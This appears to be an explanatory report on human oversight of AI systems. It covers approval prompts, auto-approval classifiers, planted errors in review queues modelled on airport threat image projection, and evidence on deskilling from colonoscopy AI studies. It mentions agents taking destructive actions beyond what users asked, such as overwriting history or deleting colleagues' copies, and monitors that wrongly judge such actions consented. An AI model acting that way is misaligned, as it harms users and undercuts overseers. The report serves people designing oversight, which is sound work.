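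In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" a code change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Users know what they meant, so an approval prompt is most useful when the classifier detects a dangerous action and an ambiguous instruction. The prompt could read, "Did you also want to delete the copies your colleagues use?"

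Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect the work they were doing. At OpenAI, a similar reviewer left only three of the 720 requests in the snapshot for the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but caution that it does not guarantee security. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

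### Choosing what the user decides

A simpler way to reduce prompts is a fixed list of which actions need approval, based on risk. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, an agent never has to ask before reading logs but always has to ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Users can easily learn such a list, but it can't cover a case like the auditor's file, where the danger depends on earlier steps.

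People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests. They may not be catching more mistakes, since someone can reject a sound plan after changing their mind. An agent can also depart from an approved plan unless software enforces it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent whose every submission is checked by software against the samples, objective, method and budget that a scientist has approved. This is harder for a request like "tidy my inbox", which has no obvious limits. Checkpoints during the task may help there, and the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

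Teams can remove the most prompts by letting an agent make reversible changes that users review later. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions on its public platform are irreversible, so asking about only those would mean 80 prompts in 10,000 actions. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions from limited context. Users can undo a mistake only if someone notices it in time, and reviewing later can leave them with more finished work than they can read. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer to users which actions are reversible. Developers can often make an action reversible by moving deleted files to a recovery folder or holding an outgoing email for ten minutes.

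An email assistant could combine these designs. It could read messages and write drafts without asking, keep deleted messages recoverable for a month, and use a classifier for routine replies. It would ask the user only before making payments, messaging new recipients or sending attachments that contain private data. Each prompt would show what would leave the account and who would receive it. Before release, the team should test both dangerous and legitimate requests at the end of a long session, when users are most likely to approve without reading.

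## Planted errors in airport screening and the upkeep of reviewers' skills

A team can plant known errors in reviewers' ordinary work to find out whether they still catch mistakes a year after release, once they have approved thousands of good outputs. A test before release can't show this. Airports have done something similar with pictures of weapons for more than twenty years.

### Weapons that aren't in the bag

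Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and almost never see one. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, the screener examines the picture again without the added image, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that screeners who don't react to a projected image in time see a message that they missed it.

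Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projected images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate for projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real items in those tests. Scores on projected images therefore reflect screeners' ability to detect real items, but they overstate it, because screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for projected images.

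Every screener in the study worked with projected images, so the study can't show whether the images improve detection. Evidence on that comes mainly from laboratory experiments with rare targets.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards once hazards became rare.

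Much of the effect occurs because people raise the alarm less readily when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they find fewer of the targets but also raise fewer false alarms. They look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. This is partly sensible, because an odd shape is probably harmless if only one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, but it becomes a problem when a miss does far more damage than a needless search.

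Someone who reviews a reliable AI's work is in a similar position. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 letters and the reviewer misses 20% of them, so 20 get through. The AI then improves to 10 mistakes in 1,000, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, misses half. Only five get through, so customers are better off. But a company that still assumes its reviewers catch 80% of mistakes will expect two to get through. The experiments used pictures, and the effect may be larger or smaller for text.

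The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Mixing in common targets of a different kind did not help people find the rare ones, so planting easy spelling mistakes probably won't help reviewers notice a rare legal error.

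*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image. Double screening is a demanding comparison because it doubles the work, while planted errors add only a few per cent. Still, there is better evidence that planted errors can measure detection than that they can improve it.

### Planting errors in an AI review queue

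Suppose an insurer's staff check AI-drafted letters about claims. The best source of errors to plant is the record of mistakes the AI has made, such as quoting the terms of an expired policy. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as leaving out the customer's right to appeal. Someone who knows the work should confirm that each planted letter is definitely wrong and that a reviewer could find the mistake using the documents on the screen.

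Staff should know that the programme exists but not which letters contain planted errors. Planting errors in about 2% of letters would be within the range that airports use. The software should plant them at random times, including the end of the day, so that reviewers can't predict them.

No planted letter should reach a customer. The program that sends letters should have a list of the planted ones and block them, whatever the reviewer decides. If it can't read the list, it should send nothing. Copies of closed claims are safest because no customer is waiting for an answer, although the team has to change the dates. If the team plants an error in a live letter, the reviewer should see the original draft afterwards and check it from scratch, as airport screeners do with the bag.

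A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted mistake, because they may have returned the letter for another reason. Reviewers should get feedback after each decision, as in training. The team also has to count the correct letters that reviewers send back. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because screeners also stop many bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. An insurer can avoid this problem by having reviewers record why they returned each letter.

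Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest testing the agent with impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to check that it reports the failure. No company seems to have published results from planting errors in its own staff's routine review of AI output. The closest example is Anthropic's study of approval prompts, but it used hired testers in a test environment.

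### What 42 catches out of 60 can show

In one month, the insurer's six reviewers check 3,000 letters, 60 of which contain planted errors. They catch 42 of the 60, or 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. If the insurer's risk assessment assumed that reviewers catch 90% of mistakes, that figure was almost certainly too high for errors like these.

The team can also estimate how many real mistakes got through. Suppose the reviewers found 63 real mistakes in the other 2,940 letters. If they catch 70% of real mistakes too, there were about 63 ÷ 0.70 = 90 in total, so they missed about 27. If the team uses the ends of the interval instead of 70%, the estimate ranges from 16 to 47. The true number is probably higher if planted errors are easier to find than real ones, as they seem to be at airports.

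Sixty planted errors a month are too few to detect most month-to-month changes in reviewers' catch rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the team needs about 290 planted errors in each period, or nearly five months' worth.

The results are even weaker evidence about individuals, because each reviewer saw only about ten planted errors. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images are needed to score a screener reliably, where reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. At ten planted errors a month, a reviewer would need almost two years to reach that level, so a single miss is a poor reason to send someone for retraining.

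A higher catch rate may only mean that reviewers have become more suspicious. Suppose they returned 2% of the roughly 2,850 correct letters this month, and next month they catch 48 of 60 planted errors but return 6% of correct letters. Their d′ falls from 2.58 to 2.40, so they are no better at telling incorrect letters from correct ones. In a month with the same number of real mistakes, they would catch about nine more of them and needlessly return about 114 more correct letters. The change is worthwhile only if a missed mistake does more than about 13 times as much harm as a needless return.

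### Trust, realism and escaped errors

Staff may see planted errors as a trap, especially if managers use the results to discipline them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a minimum. An insurer can instead show each result only to the reviewer concerned and give managers the figures for the group. Reviewers can also help choose the errors, as long as the ones they suggest go to another team.

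Planted errors can also look different from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and found about a third of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with a weapon among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag. Screeners could therefore learn to spot artificial images instead of weapons.

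In an AI review queue, a phrase that a colleague typed by hand may stand out from the AI's style. The team can mix 20 planted errors with 20 real ones and ask a few reviewers to tell them apart. If they get about half right, the planted errors are realistic enough.

Reviewers may also behave differently because they know about the tests. They can't tell which letters are planted, so they have to apply any extra care to every letter, which benefits customers for as long as it lasts. A harder problem is that reviewers may recognize errors they have seen before. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average detection rate rose to around 90%, perhaps because screeners improved or perhaps because they had seen the same images before. Scores then bunched near the top, which made them less useful for comparing people. The insurer should retire each error once a reviewer has seen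 it, and replace those that nearly everyone catches.

Live tests of the whole process are a useful supplement to projected images, which can't test bag searches or pat-downs. Airports' covert tests cover both. An insurer could similarly submit an invented claim and follow it from the first form to the final letter.

The acceptable risk of a planted error escaping depends on the work. Suppose the insurer plants 720 errors a year, reviewers miss 30% of them, and the safeguard that stops planted errors from being sent fails once in 1,000 times. One would then reach a customer about every five years. That may be tolerable for a letter the insurer can correct, but not for a drug dose. Hospitals should plant errors in the records of invented patients, in a separate copy of the system where nobody can act on them.

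### Colonoscopies without AI

Planted errors measure how well people catch mistakes while working with an AI, but not whether they can still do the work without it. Reviewers need that ability when the system fails and when they have to recognise a wrong answer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that this ability may decline.

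In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

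Other things besides the AI changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients needed the examination, and had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they were highest to begin with, which could partly be because those initial rates were high by chance.

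The results with AI add to this doubt. After AI was introduced, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials, similar systems raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Either this AI helped much less, or something other than lost skill lowered detection both with and without AI.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. To rule out ordinary drift over time, the researchers argue that people this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months, but the same argument makes a rapid loss of skill unlikely. The researchers also suggest that the endoscopists may have paid less attention on days without AI. In a later reply to letters about the study, they describe the study as "hypothesis-generating".

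*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested the idea more directly. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

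| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: adenoma found | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced: polyp found | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced: polyp found | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it, but there was no clear lasting benefit. The results don't rule out a moderate loss either. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI.

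Other studies are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six people. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes results by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. Overall, the evidence justifies measuring people's unaided performance but doesn't show that AI generally erodes it.

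### Direct answers and later mistakes

How an AI helps people may affect whether they notice its later mistakes. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) summarises Spatola's research comparing systems that give direct answers with ones that support people's own deliberation. Direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

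Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much this matters in practice. But it suggests that a test on new users can miss a problem that develops later, and Spatola recommends testing whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure. A team could randomly assign users to receive either direct answers or the relevant evidence with questions to consider, let both groups use the system for a month, and then plant the same errors for each. It should also compare the time each group takes, since direct answers may save enough work to justify a small increase in missed errors.

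### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI is the most common proposal for preserving skills. In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. They argue that handing part of a task to a reliable tool may let people use their attention better elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only if they lose abilities they need when the tool fails.

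Time without AI may not be enough to maintain skills. In the Polish study, endoscopists did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell, though the AI may not have caused the fall. Practice with feedback might work better, because people would learn what they had missed, but neither colonoscopy study tested this.

There is even less direct evidence for rotation. Screeners at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study had no comparison group of screeners who stayed in one place. Rotating between tasks may relieve tired reviewers without preserving the skill they need to judge difficult cases. To keep that skill, they have to spend some rotations doing the same work unaided.

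The insurer could have each reviewer write a few letters a month from closed claims without the AI, then show them the correct decision. Because the claims are closed, mistakes would not affect customers. The insurer should measure unaided performance before introducing the AI, then give the AI to half the staff a few months before the rest. If unaided accuracy falls only among those who already have the AI, that is better evidence of lost skill than the Polish study could provide. The insurer can then randomly assign some of them to practise and see whether their accuracy recovers.
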